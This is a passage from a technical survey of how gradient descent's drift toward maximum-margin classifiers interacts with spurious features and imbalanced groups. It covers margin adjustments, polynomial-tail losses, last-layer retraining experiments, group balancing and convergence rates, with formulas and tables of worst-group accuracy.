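where g(t) is the expected value of max(0, G + t), D = ρ‖μ‖ and h = ρd/(2‖μ‖n). At this ratio, the shortfalls of the two classes add up to the same total. For small π and moderate values of the other quantities, λ grows roughly as 1/√π, so a class with 1% of the data needs about ten times the other class's margin. With extreme imbalance the formula can give a negative λ, which few people would use in practice.

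Lyu and colleagues analyse extreme imbalance separately, letting π shrink while ‖μ‖ and the number of minority examples, n₊, grow with d. Their results depend on how the number of features per minority example, d/n₊, compares with the strength of the signal.

| Signal strength | Ordinary SVM | Rebalanced SVM |
|---|---|---|
| High: d/n₊ far below ‖μ‖² | Both errors tend to 0 | Both errors tend to 0 |
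| Moderate: d/n₊ between ‖μ‖² and ‖μ‖⁴ | Minority error tends to 1 | Both errors tend to 0 |
| Low: d/n₊ far above ‖μ‖⁴ | No better than guessing | No better than guessing |

Rebalancing is decisive in the moderate phase, where the SVM's direction is useful but its intercept assigns almost every new example to the majority class. The ratio must be well above (d/n₊)/‖μ‖² and well below √(d/n₊). With 100 features per minority example and ‖μ‖² = 25, that would put it between 4 and 10, although a limit theorem is only a rough guide to particular numbers.

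### How much extra margin a group needs

*Importance Tempering* (Lu, Izzo and colleagues, 2022) also has a square-root rule, but for a different reason. Its loss is exp(−f_g·s), where the temperature f_g plays the same role as Δ in the VS-loss. The paper extends the limit result to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. Any limiting direction of training then satisfies the first-order conditions for the smallest parameters that give each example a score of at least 1/f_g. A deep network may have several such solutions, so the guarantee is weaker than in the linear case.

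Their temperature rule for the worst class comes from an upper bound on its error:

highest class error ≲ max over classes i of f_i·√(complexity / n_i)

If the sum of the temperatures is fixed, the bound is lowest when f_i/√n_i is the same for both classes. Then f_i ∝ √n_i, so the ratio of the margins is the square root of the ratio of the class sizes. The theorem covers two-layer networks when the groups are the two classes. Minimising the bound need not minimise the error, but the rule worked well in experiments. Lu and colleagues used two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, with an imbalance of 100:1. They raised the size ratio to powers between 0 and 1 and found the best results near 0.5. On CIFAR-10, worst-class accuracy was 21.5% with ordinary training, 33.2% with weights and 57.2% with tempering.

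There is no such rule for groups with a spurious feature. Lu and colleagues return to Sagawa and colleagues' memorisation model, in which a classifier that uses the spurious feature can have a small norm because it has to memorise only the minority examples. A larger minority margin increases the norm needed to memorise each of them. Lu and colleagues prove that if memorising adds enough to the norm and the core feature is informative enough, some λ gives a classifier that ignores the spurious feature a norm no larger than that of any classifier that ignores the core feature. The SVM can use both features, so this comparison does not determine its error. But they also prove that some λ brings the worst-group error below 1/2 in the setting where Sagawa and colleagues proved it was at least 2/3. Neither theorem gives a formula for λ, and Lu and colleagues recommend tuning it by hand.

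The idealised version of the memorisation model gives an idea of the size required. With the same noise levels as before, but with minority examples now required to reach λ instead of 1, a numerical solution gives:

| Minority share | Worst-group error at λ = 1 | Square-root λ | Worst-group error at that λ | λ that removes the spurious weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 33% | 1.7 | 20% | 2.1 |
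| 10% | 58% | 3.0 | 25% | 5.2 |
| 5% | 79% | 4.4 | 29% | 11.3 |

The values in the last column give every group the lowest possible error, 16%. The square-root rule achieves most of the improvement, but never all of it. For minority shares below about 0.8%, some spurious weight remains however large λ is, though the harm can be small. At the 2,000:1 imbalance in Sagawa and colleagues' theorem, a very large λ would still reduce the error to about 19%.

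The right ratio also depends heavily on the dimension. When there are so many features that the SVM is approximately the sum of y_i·x_i, requiring λ times the margin on minority examples multiplies their coefficients by λ. With p points in each majority group and m in each minority group, the spurious parts cancel when λ = p/m. For groups of 10,000 and 100, this gives λ = 100, whereas the square-root rule gives 10 and the disc example needs only 1.62. Group sizes alone therefore cannot determine the margins, and in practice one needs validation data with group labels to choose them.

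With a hand-tuned temperature, Lu and colleagues' method performed about as well as group DRO. Without strong L2 regularisation, its worst-group accuracy was 89.1% on CelebA and 88.7% on Waterbirds, against 88.3% and 86.0% for group DRO. With strong regularisation, it scored higher than group DRO on CelebA (90.1% against 88.9%) but lower on Waterbirds (89.5% against 91.4%). In their experiment on network width, tempering did best at the largest width and weighting at a much smaller one. However, they stopped each CelebA run at the epoch with the best worst-group validation accuracy, so the experiment doesn't directly test where training would end up.

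### Losses with polynomial tails

Weights drop out because the logistic loss falls exponentially. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, therefore replace its tail with a power law. Above a threshold β, their loss is

1 / [s − (β − 1)]^α

and below β it can be any function that keeps the whole loss convex, smooth and decreasing. On separable data, gradient descent converges to the direction that minimises

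Σ q_i / (y_i·w·x_i)^α over unit vectors w that separate the data

where q_i is the weight on example i. The weights therefore keep their effect in the limit, and every training point counts, not only the support vectors. The threshold, the starting point and the lower part of the loss make no difference to the limit.

The weights needed are surprisingly large. Suppose the dimension is so high that each example's score depends only on its own coefficient c_i. With α = 1, training minimises Σ q_i/c_i for a fixed Σ c_i², which makes c_i proportional to the cube root of q_i. If the majority class is t times as large as the minority, each minority example needs t times the coefficient of a majority example for the two classes to contribute equally. Its weight must therefore be t³ times as large (a million for a 100:1 imbalance), whereas standard importance weighting would use t.

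Wang and colleagues prove a matching result for two classes with means at right angles to each other. If the weight is between t³/2 and 2t³, the error on balanced test data is at most

exp(−c·(n/t)·‖μ‖⁴/d)

with high probability, where c is a constant. In the same setting, the SVM's error is at least 1/8. The theorem requires ‖μ‖² to be at least of order n²·log n and d at least of order n‖μ‖², so there must be far more features than examples. Since n/t is approximately the number of minority examples, the bound is small when the features per minority example are well below ‖μ‖⁴. This is also where Lyu and colleagues place the border between moderate and low signal.

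In simulations with 100 examples and a million features, the cubic weight gave the lowest error at every imbalance tested, and the standard weight did well only when the imbalance was mild. Without weights, the polynomial loss performed about as badly as the SVM. Changing the loss's tail makes weights effective but does not alone help the minority. For neural networks trained on an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, Wang and colleagues report up to 9% higher test accuracy than with weighted cross-entropy, the usual extension of the logistic loss.

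### When the core feature has no noise

All of these methods need to know which training examples belong to the minority. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don’t blame Dataset Shift!*, propose a remedy that does not: give every training example the same margin. They consider tasks such as recognising hair colour, in which the core feature determines the label. Their linear model of such a task has the inputs

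x = (B·a, y, noise)

where the attribute a equals the label y in, say, 90% of examples, B is greater than 1, and the noise is standard Gaussian in the other d − 2 features. The second feature is the label itself, so a perfect classifier exists and is easy to describe.

Gradient descent still did not find it. Puli and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with B = 10 and d = 300. It fitted all the training data, but its test accuracy was about 90% on the majority and 30% on the minority. There were more examples than features, so the model was not overparameterised in the usual sense.

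Their Theorem 1 explains the result. Let k be the number of minority examples, in both classes together. If n is large enough, k is below n/10, and

d ≥ C₁·k·log(3n) and B > C₂·√(d/k)

for certain constants C₁ and C₂, then with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n) the SVM depends more on the spurious feature than on the core one. Its accuracy on new minority examples is then at most 50%. This is stronger than the bound of Nagarajan and colleagues, which shows that the spurious weight is positive but not that it does any harm.

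The conditions come from comparing the lengths of the weight vectors. The classifier that uses only the core feature has ‖w‖² = 1. Using the spurious feature instead contributes only about 1/B² to ‖w‖², because that feature is so large, but it gives each minority example a score of −1. Raising that score to 1 by memorising the example's noise adds about 4/d. With k minority examples, the total is 1/B² + 4k/d, which is below 1 if B is large and k is less than about d/4. Memorising noise also disturbs the scores of majority examples, so the theorem needs an additional logarithmic factor.

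This is compatible with Chaudhuri and colleagues' theorem that the SVM converges to the invariant classifier when the difference in reach becomes negligible, although the two results seem to conflict. The theorem keeps the number of features fixed while every group grows, whereas Puli and colleagues require more features than minority examples. In their model, too, the harm disappears when the minority is large enough. Multiplying every input by its label turns majority examples into (B, 1, noise) and minority examples into (−B, 1, noise). If the minority's noise vectors surround the origin, some weighted average of the minority examples is (−B, 1, 0). Any w that gives every example a score of at least 1 also gives this average a score of at least 1, and the same holds for (B, 1, 0) in the majority. Adding the two inequalities shows that the core weight must be at least 1. The shortest w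 that satisfies this uses only the core feature.

Gaussian noise vectors are more likely than not to surround the origin once there are more than 2(d − 2) of them. When they do, the SVM ignores the spurious feature completely, even if the majority is still nine times as large as the minority. The experiment would have needed about 600 minority examples to pass that threshold, and it had about 100. Waterbirds has 240 minority images and CelebA has 1,387 blond men, both fewer than the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50's last layer. By this count, real datasets are closer to Puli and colleagues' conditions, although real features vary mostly along a few directions and so leave less room for memorising.

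### Equal margins for every example

In Puli and colleagues' model, a classifier that gives every training example the same positive margin uses only the core feature. They prove in Theorem 2 that this holds with probability one when there are more examples than features and at least one example is from the minority group. Each example adds one equation, so the equations outnumber the unknown weights, and because the noise is random, no other solution satisfies them all.

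The theorem depends on the core feature having no noise. If birds of the same class differ in how clearly they show the core feature, no classifier with fewer features than examples can give them all exactly the same score. It can only make the scores as similar as possible, for instance by minimising their squared deviation from a common value, which is least-squares regression on the label. This regression uses any feature that helps predict the label on average. In the earlier example with groups of 10,000 and 100, it tilts w by about 20 degrees towards the spurious feature, compared with 12.9 degrees for the SVM, and its worst-group error is about 17 times the SVM's. Adding data in the same proportions does not reduce this tilt, whereas the SVM's tilt tends to zero if the groups stay separable. Under the assumptions of the tail theorem, uniform margins can therefore be the worse choice.

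Puli and colleagues propose four losses that favour uniform margins. Each stops rewarding higher scores beyond some point, so w has no reason to grow without bound:

- σ-damp multiplies the score by a factor that shrinks as the score grows, then applies the logistic loss. With temperature T, the loss is lowest at a score of about 1.28T.
- σ-stitch uses the logistic loss up to a score u and its mirror image beyond that.
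- marg-log adds a penalty proportional to log(1 + s²).
- Spectral decoupling, which other researchers had proposed earlier for a different reason, adds a penalty proportional to s².

They compared these losses with ERM and two methods that use a first network to guess which examples are in the minority. Just Train Twice (JTT) gives those examples more weight when it trains a second network, and Correct-n-Contrast (CNC) trains the second network to represent examples with the same label similarly. The third dataset, CivilComments, has online comments to classify as toxic or not, and mentions of demographic groups are the spurious feature. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. Puli and colleagues chose settings using group labels in the validation data for the first three columns, and only class labels for the last three.

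| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments | CelebA, no group labels | Waterbirds, no group labels | CivilComments, no group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.8 | 70.8 | 60.1 | 57.5 | 69.1 | 60.7 |
| JTT | 75.2 | 71.7 | 69.9 | 53.3 | 71.7 | 53.4 |
| CNC | 81.1 | 68.0 | 68.8 | 67.8 | 60.0 | 61.4 |
| σ-damp | 79.4 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 70.8 | 74.8 | 65.6 |
| σ-stitch | 81.1 | 75.9 | 67.8 | 76.7 | 74.5 | 66.0 |
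| marg-log | 82.8 | 78.2 | 68.4 | 74.2 | 77.9 | 66.8 |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4 | 80.5 | 69.9 | 70.3 | 78.7 | 67.8 |

All four losses beat ERM on every dataset, and their advantage over the two-stage methods is clearest without group labels. Each figure averages only two runs, so small differences between the losses mean little. The comparison is good evidence that limiting scores helps, but weaker evidence that maximising the margin caused ERM's errors. ERM's own worst-group accuracy on CelebA varied by more than 20 points with the learning rate and weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Its best network came from the 13th pass through the training data, when the average loss was still about 0.4 in both the majority and the minority. At that loss, typical scores are below 1, whereas ERM approaches the maximum-margin classifier only as scores grow without bound.

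## The case that group balance does the work

A simpler explanation for poor worst-group accuracy is that it results from the make-up of the data and has little to do with the maximum-margin classifier. Hill and colleagues came to this view after their experiments contradicted the explanation they had set out to support, which was that a method called last-layer retraining works because of the link between the maximum-margin classifier and worst-group accuracy.

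### Last-layer retraining

Last-layer retraining first trains a whole network by ERM. It then freezes every layer but the last, resets the last layer, and retrains it on held-out examples. This second stage is logistic regression on fixed features, so the theory of linear classifiers applies to it directly. The method assumes that the network has learned both the core and the spurious features, but that the last layer combines them incorrectly.

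The best-known version, deep feature reweighting (DFR), makes all groups in the held-out set equal in size, usually by discarding examples. It needs group labels only for the held-out set. Class-balanced last-layer retraining makes the classes equal in size but leaves the groups within each class unequal. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) keeps the original proportions but gives more weight to examples that the first-stage network did badly on.

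DFR's benefit is unsurprising, given what balancing does elsewhere. But in a 2023 paper, LaBonte and two colleagues reported that worst-group accuracy improved even when the held-out set was a random part of the training set, with the same imbalance. They called this a "free lunch". It is hard to see why retraining one layer on more of the same data should make a network fairer to its minority groups.

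### The hypothesis

Hill and colleagues answered by combining implicit bias with neural collapse, in which the last-layer features of all training examples in a class converge to the class mean. Most of the training waterbirds appear on water, so the waterbird mean would mostly reflect the majority group. A classifier that separates the two class means would then rely on the background as well as the bird.

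Earlier research had found that collapse happens only on training examples. On held-out examples, the groups should still be spread out, and gradient descent on their features should approach the maximum-margin classifier. Under the conditions in Chaudhuri and colleagues' theorem, that is the invariant classifier.

This last step was doubtful even before any experiment. The theorem requires the difference in reach between groups to be small compared with the spurious offset, and drawing a random fifth of the data does not make it smaller. A fifth of the Waterbirds training set has about 700 landbirds in one group and 37 in the other, and about 211 waterbirds in one group and 11 in the other. With Gaussian noise, the larger group would reach further than the smaller one by about 1.0 standard deviations for landbirds and 1.2 for waterbirds, slightly more than in the full training set. So the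 theorem gives no reason to expect an improvement from an imbalanced held-out set.

### Looking for neural collapse

Hill and colleagues ran their tests on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI. The task in MultiNLI is to predict whether the second sentence in a pair contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. The spurious feature is a negation word in the second sentence, which is more common in contradictions. They used a ResNet-50 for images and BERT-Base, a standard language model, for text, and ran each experiment with three random seeds.

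They measured collapse by

NC₁ = trace(Σ_A·Σ_R⁺) / number of classes

where Σ_A is the covariance of the features within classes, Σ_R is the covariance of the class means, and ⁺ denotes a pseudo-inverse. With two classes, the formula reduces to

NC₁ = ½ × (spread within classes / half the distance between the class means)²

where only the spread along the line joining the two means counts. Complete collapse makes it zero. The covariance matrices were too large to store (150 GiB for the image networks), so Hill and colleagues estimated the trace from random vectors z. The average of zᵀMz over many such vectors approaches the trace of M, and it takes only about 2 MiB of memory to compute.

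On all four datasets, NC₁ dropped during the first few passes through the training data and then stayed roughly constant. It was still not approaching zero after more than three times the standard number of steps, and its training and held-out values were within a factor of ten of each other. An earlier workshop paper by Hill and colleagues used smaller networks for this test and found partial collapse on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. By the end of that paper's long runs, NC₁ was at least ten times higher on held-out data than on training data, but collapse was still incomplete at the standard stopping point.

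These results rule out complete collapse, but they are less informative about minority groups. NC₁ averages over all examples, and waterbirds on land are only 1.2% of Waterbirds. If that whole group were at the waterbird mean in training and at the landbird mean in new data, NC₁ would differ by only about 0.02. The measured features also differ somewhat from the last layer's input. The image networks' 100,352 features are 2,048 features at each of 49 positions in the image, and a ResNet-50 averages over the positions before its last layer. Some of the measured spread may reflect only where the bird is in the picture.

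### How close the last layer comes to the SVM

Next, Hill and colleagues compared the retrained last layer with an SVM trained on the same held-out features. They scaled both weight vectors to length one and tracked the distance between them. After ten times the standard number of steps, the last layer had still not converged to the SVM.

The experiment with ten times as many steps used a learning rate of 0.001, while the other retraining experiments used 0.01. When steps are small, progress depends roughly on the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so this experiment amounts to about one standard run. It therefore provides little evidence about much longer training. It does show that last-layer retraining as people normally use it stops well before reaching the SVM, which is enough to undermine the hypothesis.

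On some of the datasets, training may have no hard-margin SVM to converge to. The Waterbirds held-out set has about 960 images and 2,048 features, so a linear classifier can almost certainly separate it. The CivilComments held-out set has about 22,600 comments, and BERT-Base supplies only 768 features, so probably no linear classifier fits all of those labels.

### Does a group's margin predict its accuracy?

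Hill and colleagues also reasoned that if a large margin makes the classifier robust, groups with larger minimum margins on the held-out set should have higher test accuracy. They computed the correlation between minimum margin and test accuracy for each group across the three seeds. It ranged from 0.27 to 0.29 on Waterbirds, from 0.46 to 0.53 on CelebA, from −0.14 to 0.06 on CivilComments, and from 0.21 to 0.50 on MultiNLI. With Swin-Tiny, an image network of a different design, it ranged from 0.16 to 0.47 on the two image datasets.

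These correlations are weak evidence against the link. If each one rests on three points, one per seed, then two unrelated quantities would give a correlation above 0.5 or below -0.5 two times out of three. Leaving misclassified points out of the minimum margin adds noise, because a classifier that gets its hardest example slightly wrong can have a larger minimum margin than one that gets it barely right. The formula also does not divide by the length of w, so the margin partly reflects the size of the weights.

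Even with perfect measurements and many seeds, the correlation could be low when the link holds. In the disc model, a group's margin is the distance D from its mean to the boundary minus its reach R, but for given noise only D affects its error rate. Suppose that across runs D varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, and R varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.43, as the maximum of 100 standard normal values does. The correlation between D and the margin is then

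0.1 / √(0.1² + 0.43²) ≈ 0.23

Comparing different groups would not work either. The SVM tends to equalize the groups' smallest margins, whatever their error rates. In the earlier example with groups of 10,000 and 100, both groups had a smallest margin of 2.67, but the minority's error rate was about 3,000 times the majority's.

In their workshop paper, Hill and colleagues also tried the average margin over all of a group's training points. On MultiNLI, its correlation with test accuracy was between 0.82 and 0.93, compared with 0.03 to 0.73 for the minimum margin. On Waterbirds, the average margin's correlation with test accuracy was positive for two groups and negative for the other two. An average is much less sensitive than a minimum to one odd example, and it is closer to D, so it should track accuracy better. These results are more informative about the minimum margin as a measurement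 than about which classifier is most robust.

### Changing the balance directly

The strongest part of the paper is an experiment in which Hill and colleagues controlled the group ratio, the size of the minority groups divided by the size of the majority groups. They set it to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1 in the first stage and, separately, in the held-out set. They kept the classes equal in size and the total amount of data in each stage constant. For a fair comparison, they also gave the held-out examples to the networks trained only by ERM.

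Last-layer retraining clearly beat ERM only when the held-out set had a higher group ratio than the first-stage training set. Retraining reduced worst-group accuracy when the held-out set's ratio was lower. A network retrained at a given ratio also performed much like one trained by ERM at that ratio from the start, especially on CivilComments. Swin-Tiny showed the same pattern on the image datasets.

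Hill and colleagues summarise the results with correlations between the worst-group accuracy of ERM and that of last-layer retraining:

| Dataset | Lowest r at any held-out ratio | Highest r | Average r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| CelebA | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| CivilComments | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| MultiNLI | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

These correlations compare two methods, with one coefficient for each held-out ratio, so they do not measure how well balance predicts accuracy. The layout suggests that only the first-stage ratio varies within each coefficient. If so, a high r means that retraining keeps some of the effect of the first stage's balance, presumably through the features. The better evidence that held-out balance matters is that retraining helps when the ratio rises and hurts when it falls. The CelebA correlation is also unstable, since the workshop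 paper reported one above 0.99.

The next experiment used the datasets' ordinary proportions, without any balancing. Last-layer retraining was either worse than ERM or within one standard deviation of it on all four datasets. On MultiNLI, ERM did better than every version of retraining. So retraining did not produce the gain that the hypothesis was supposed to explain.

### Where the free lunch came from

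Hill and colleagues trace the 2023 result to two details of its set-up. On Waterbirds, the held-out examples came from the validation set, which has 467 landbirds on land and 466 on water, and 133 waterbirds on each. Balancing the classes there also balances the groups. On CelebA and CivilComments, the first-stage networks were trained with upsampling, which draws examples from the smaller class more often. Upsampling makes ERM perform worse on these datasets, so retraining was compared with a weak baseline.

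AFR balances the groups less directly. It gives each held-out example a weight proportional to

exp(−γ·p̂) / (size of its class)

where p̂ is the probability that the first-stage network assigns to the correct label. Minority examples tend to have a low p̂. With γ = 4, for instance, an example with p̂ = 0.2 counts about 16 times as much as one from the same class with p̂ = 0.9. At γ = 0, AFR is the same as class-balanced retraining.

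Fixed weights have no effect at the maximum-margin limit, so the success of these weights suggests that either retraining stops far from that limit or the held-out data are not separable.

Retraining does have one advantage that balance alone does not explain. When poor class balancing had badly damaged a network's worst-group accuracy, retraining the last layer on class-balanced data could raise it to the level of the best class-balanced ERM network. On CelebA, this worked even after upweighting (multiplying the loss on the smaller class) had produced a very poor first-stage network, so the features must have remained usable. In three combinations of methods, on CelebA and CivilComments, retraining beat every ERM network by at least one standard deviation. Hill and colleagues suggest that the particular examples in the held-out set might be responsible, but with three seeds and dozens of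 combinations, chance could also produce a few such cases.

### Why balance matters before training converges

Hill and colleagues leave open how a better group ratio changes the weights on the core and spurious features. In the four-group model, at least part of the answer does not involve margins. If the last layer starts from zero, every example has equal weight in the first gradient, so the first step of gradient descent points along the average of y·x. Ignoring noise, this average is μ + [(p − m)/(p + m)]·ψ. This is also the SVM's direction in very high dimensions, but gradient descent reaches it after one step in any dimension.

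The next table gives the worst-group error of this one-step classifier at the five group ratios in the experiment, assuming a core offset of 2, a spurious offset of 1.5, Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and enough data for the noise to average out.

| Group ratio m/p | Tilt towards the spurious feature | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 34.2° | 20.8% |
| 0.1 | 31.5° | 17.9% |
| 0.2 | 26.6° | 13.2% |
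| 0.5 | 14.0° | 5.7% |
| 1 | 0° | 2.3% |

With groups of equal size, later steps also add no spurious weight. As long as w has none, an example's score depends only on its core feature and noise. Majority and minority examples then contribute equally to the gradient on average, and their spurious parts cancel. Balanced data therefore lead to the invariant classifier at every stage of training, whereas the link to the maximum-margin classifier applies only to the end of training.

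This makes balance a better explanation of short training runs, but it also limits what we can learn about the link from the balance experiments. Chaudhuri and colleagues' theorem also implies that the SVM becomes robust when the groups are made equal, because equal groups have equal reach, and the account in which the SVM memorises individual examples implies the same. All three mechanisms predict that worst-group accuracy rises with the group ratio, as Hill and colleagues found. Their results count strongly against the link as an explanation of last-layer retraining. The results do not contradict the theorem, because Hill and colleagues did not check whether the groups had equal reach, whether the noise was the same in every direction, or whether the held-out data were separable.

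Some of their other results suggest that implicit bias still matters when the whole network is trained. They compared three ways of giving all groups equal total weight: discarding examples, upsampling the smaller groups and upweighting them. With upsampling and upweighting, worst-group accuracy fell sharply during training on CelebA and CivilComments, and upweighting also failed on MultiNLI. Discarding examples avoided these failures.

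Equal total weight therefore cannot fully explain the results. One would expect the collapses if the effect of the extra weight on the minority fades as the network fits every training example, while discarded majority examples stay out of training. For MultiNLI, Hill and colleagues suggest instead that upweighting amplifies noise in the very small minority groups. Discarding also worked best on CelebA when only the last layer was retrained. Fading weights are a less likely reason there, because the last layer stays far from its limit.

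### What balancing costs

The main cost of discarding examples is a smaller dataset. Kini and colleagues work this out for two Gaussian classes when the number of features d and the number of examples n are both large. If the minority class is a share π of the data, equalising the classes leaves 2πn examples, so the number of features per example rises from d/n to

d / (2πn)

The subsampled SVM then has the same error rate as an SVM trained on balanced data with that many features per example. When π = 5%, subsampling increases the number of features per example tenfold.

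The loss of accuracy is smaller than this factor suggests, because the minority class already limits how well training can find the right direction. Consider a simpler classifier that points along the difference between the two class averages, with its boundary halfway between the class means. If the means are μ and −μ and the noise has variance 1 in each feature, half the difference between the averages is μ plus a noise vector with squared length

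(d/4)·(1/n₊ + 1/n₋)

where n₊ and n₋ are the class sizes. For d = n and π = 5%, this is 5.3 with all the data and 10 after subsampling. Discarding 90% of the examples less than doubles the noise. If μ has length 2, the error rate rises from 9.4% to 14.3%.

Subsampling still discards data unnecessarily if the only problem is unequal classes, since shifting the intercept can fix that. Kini and colleagues simulated this case with 500 features, a 5% minority and class means at a distance of 4 from the origin. Subsampling gave the SVM a lower balanced error, which is the average of the two classes' error rates, than ordinary training on all the data. But an SVM trained on all the data with the best margin ratio between the classes had lower balanced and overall error than both. This held at every ratio of features to training examples that they tried.

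Unequal group sizes are harder to correct because they tilt the boundary. With linear classifiers on Waterbirds, Kini and colleagues found that subsampling gave a lower worst-group error than the ordinary SVM or an SVM with larger margins for smaller groups, although they had not tuned those margins carefully. But subsampling more than tripled the overall error because the majority groups did worse.

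This seems to conflict with the rise in average accuracy that Chaudhuri and colleagues saw when they balanced Waterbirds. The two results may differ because the averages weight the groups differently. The Waterbirds test set puts half of each type of bird on each background, so the minority groups make up half of it, compared with only 5% of the training set. Balancing can raise average accuracy over the test set's mix of groups while lowering it over the training set's mix.

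### Mixing the two kinds of resampling

Duplicating minority examples, or combining duplication with discarding, can also balance a dataset. Loffredo, Pastore and colleagues (2024), in *Restoring balance*, calculate which combination is best for a linear classifier with two classes of unequal size. Their analysis uses methods from statistical physics and becomes exact as the number of features and the sizes of both classes grow in proportion. It uses only the class means and a shared covariance matrix to describe the data.

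One approach counts each minority example c times and discards majority examples until the classes match. This is pure undersampling when c = 1, and pure oversampling when c equals the original ratio of majority to minority examples. Pure undersampling was never the best choice in the cases tested. Pure oversampling gave the highest balanced accuracy under mild imbalance, and a mixture of the two did under severe imbalance. Experiments with real images showed the same pattern.

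These results do not carry over to the maximum-margin classifier, because duplicating a point does not change the convex hull of its class. Loffredo and colleagues study a soft-margin classifier, in which w has a fixed length and every example that scores below a target κ adds to the loss, so duplicates have a lasting effect. For an SVM that fits all its training data, a mixture affects the result only through the number of majority examples it keeps.

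The target κ also affects how much balance matters. Raising it improved balanced accuracy when the classes were equal in size, but narrowed the range of class proportions in which the classifier did better than guessing. At a very high κ, almost every example falls short of the target and influences the boundary, so group or class size affects the boundary directly, much as it does for an SVM in very high dimensions. Loffredo and colleagues find that class imbalance mainly affects the intercept. They do not analyse spurious features, so the best mixture for unequal groups could be different.

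### When equal groups are not the best mix

On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the group ratio approached 1. Hill and colleagues explain this by citing Qiao and colleagues, who found in 2025 that the best mix for this dataset over-represents the majority groups. The amount of data was the same at every ratio, so a smaller sample cannot be the reason.

The four-group model suggests one way this could happen. Balanced groups are ideal in that model because all four groups have the same noise. Suppose instead that the noise has a standard deviation of 1.2 in the majority groups and 1 in the minority groups, with a core offset of 2 and a spurious offset of 1. The invariant classifier then misclassifies 4.8% of the majority and 2.3% of the minority. Tilting it about 10 degrees towards the spurious feature makes both error rates 3.7%, the lowest worst-group error a linear classifier can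 achieve. Giving the majority and minority equal influence in training may not produce this tilt, but including a larger share of majority examples can.

MultiNLI is therefore also an exception to Hill and colleagues' suggestion that DFR probably sets an upper limit on how well retraining methods can do without group labels. On MultiNLI, a method that happened to leave the majority groups somewhat larger could do better than one that made all groups the same size.

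## Whether training reaches the maximum-margin classifier

Balancing the groups helps from the first step of training, whereas the theorems about margins describe where gradient descent on a linear classifier would end up if it ran forever. Real training stops early, often uses a different optimiser, and usually adjusts a whole network. The last layers that Hill and colleagues retrained were still far from the maximum-margin classifier (SVM) when training stopped, and there are reasons to expect the same elsewhere.

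### How slow the approach is

Soudry and colleagues show that, for almost every separable dataset, the distance between the direction of w after t steps and the SVM direction shrinks like 1/log t. The shortfall in the margin shrinks at the same rate, while the training loss falls much faster, like 1/t.

Halving a distance of order 1/log t requires squaring the number of steps. If gradient descent is 10 degrees from the SVM after 1,000 steps, it needs about a million steps to get within 5 degrees and 10¹² to get within 2.5. At 1,000 steps a second, 10¹² steps take 32 years. The loss falls by a factor of about 1,000 while the angle shrinks from 10 degrees to 5, so a tiny training loss doesn't show that w is close to its limit.

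Convergence is slow because the gradient shrinks along with the loss, so the length of w grows only like log t. The part of w learned early in training stays roughly constant in size, and its share of w falls only as the rest grows.

Whether longer training helps the minority depends on the direction of the first step. In the disc example with groups of 10,000 and 100, the first step of gradient descent from zero tilts w by 26.1 degrees towards the spurious feature. Further training reduces the tilt towards the SVM's 12.9 degrees, which divides the worst-group error by about 200, even though the SVM is not robust. If the loss gives all groups equal total weight, the first step has no tilt, so training towards the same 12.9-degree limit makes the classifier worse for the minority. Early stopping therefore protects the minority when the loss is weighted this way, but can hurt it when the loss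 is unweighted.

### The spurious weight that slow training leaves behind

In some datasets, the SVM puts no weight on the spurious feature, but gradient descent still uses it at any realistic stopping time. Nagarajan and colleagues call the cause a statistical skew, and they distinguish it from geometric skew, which makes the SVM itself rely on the spurious feature. In their four-point task, the core feature equals the label y, and the spurious feature is yB with probability p and −yB otherwise.

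With the exponential loss, this case is simple enough to solve. Let u be the weight on the core feature, and let v be B times the weight on the spurious one. A majority example then has score u + v and a minority example has score u − v, so the average loss is

p·exp(−(u + v)) + (1 − p)·exp(−(u − v))

The pulls of the two groups on the spurious weight cancel when p·exp(−v) = (1 − p)·exp(v), which gives

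v = ½·ln(p/(1 − p))

Starting from zero, v rises to this value and stays there. Training never removes the spurious weight. Meanwhile u keeps growing, approximately as ln(2√(p(1 − p))·t), where t is now the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The ratio v/u therefore tends to zero, but only like 1/ln t. For B = 1, the tilt of w towards the spurious feature is:

| Majority share p | t = 10³ | t = 10⁶ | t = 10¹² |
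|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.7° | 4.7° | 2.3° |
| 95% | 13.6° | 6.5° | 3.1° |
| 99% | 23.1° | 10.7° | 5.0° |

The SVM's tilt is zero in every row. Nagarajan and colleagues prove a similar result for any dataset that meets their conditions and has no geometric skew. Their Theorem 2 says that the spurious part of a score, divided by the core part, is at most of the order of

ln(p/(1 − p)) / ln t

They also give a lower bound that shrinks like 1/ln t and is positive whenever p exceeds ½.

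Group weights counter this effect well. If they give the majority and minority equal total weight, p is effectively ½ and v stays at zero throughout training. The same weights do not affect the SVM limit, so weighting can help only because training stops before reaching it.

However, a tilt doesn't always cause errors. When B = 1, u is always larger than v, so the classifier labels all four points correctly from the first step. It misclassifies new examples only if they differ from the training examples, for instance because the core feature is weaker or the spurious one is stronger.

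To test for the effect in networks, Nagarajan and colleagues had to rule out geometric skew. They made two copies of a set of images, one in which a spurious feature agreed with the label and one in which it disagreed. They then duplicated the first copy until it outnumbered the second 10 to 1. Duplicating images does not change the linear SVM, but networks trained on the duplicated data still relied more on the spurious feature, both for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10 photographs with a coloured line added. The tests varied both the strength of the spurious feature and its correlation with the label. Overall accuracy was low in the photograph experiment because it had only 5,000 distinct images.

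### Adam and a different margin

The optimiser Adam changes the limit as well as the speed. It keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient. Its update is

w ← w − η·m/√v

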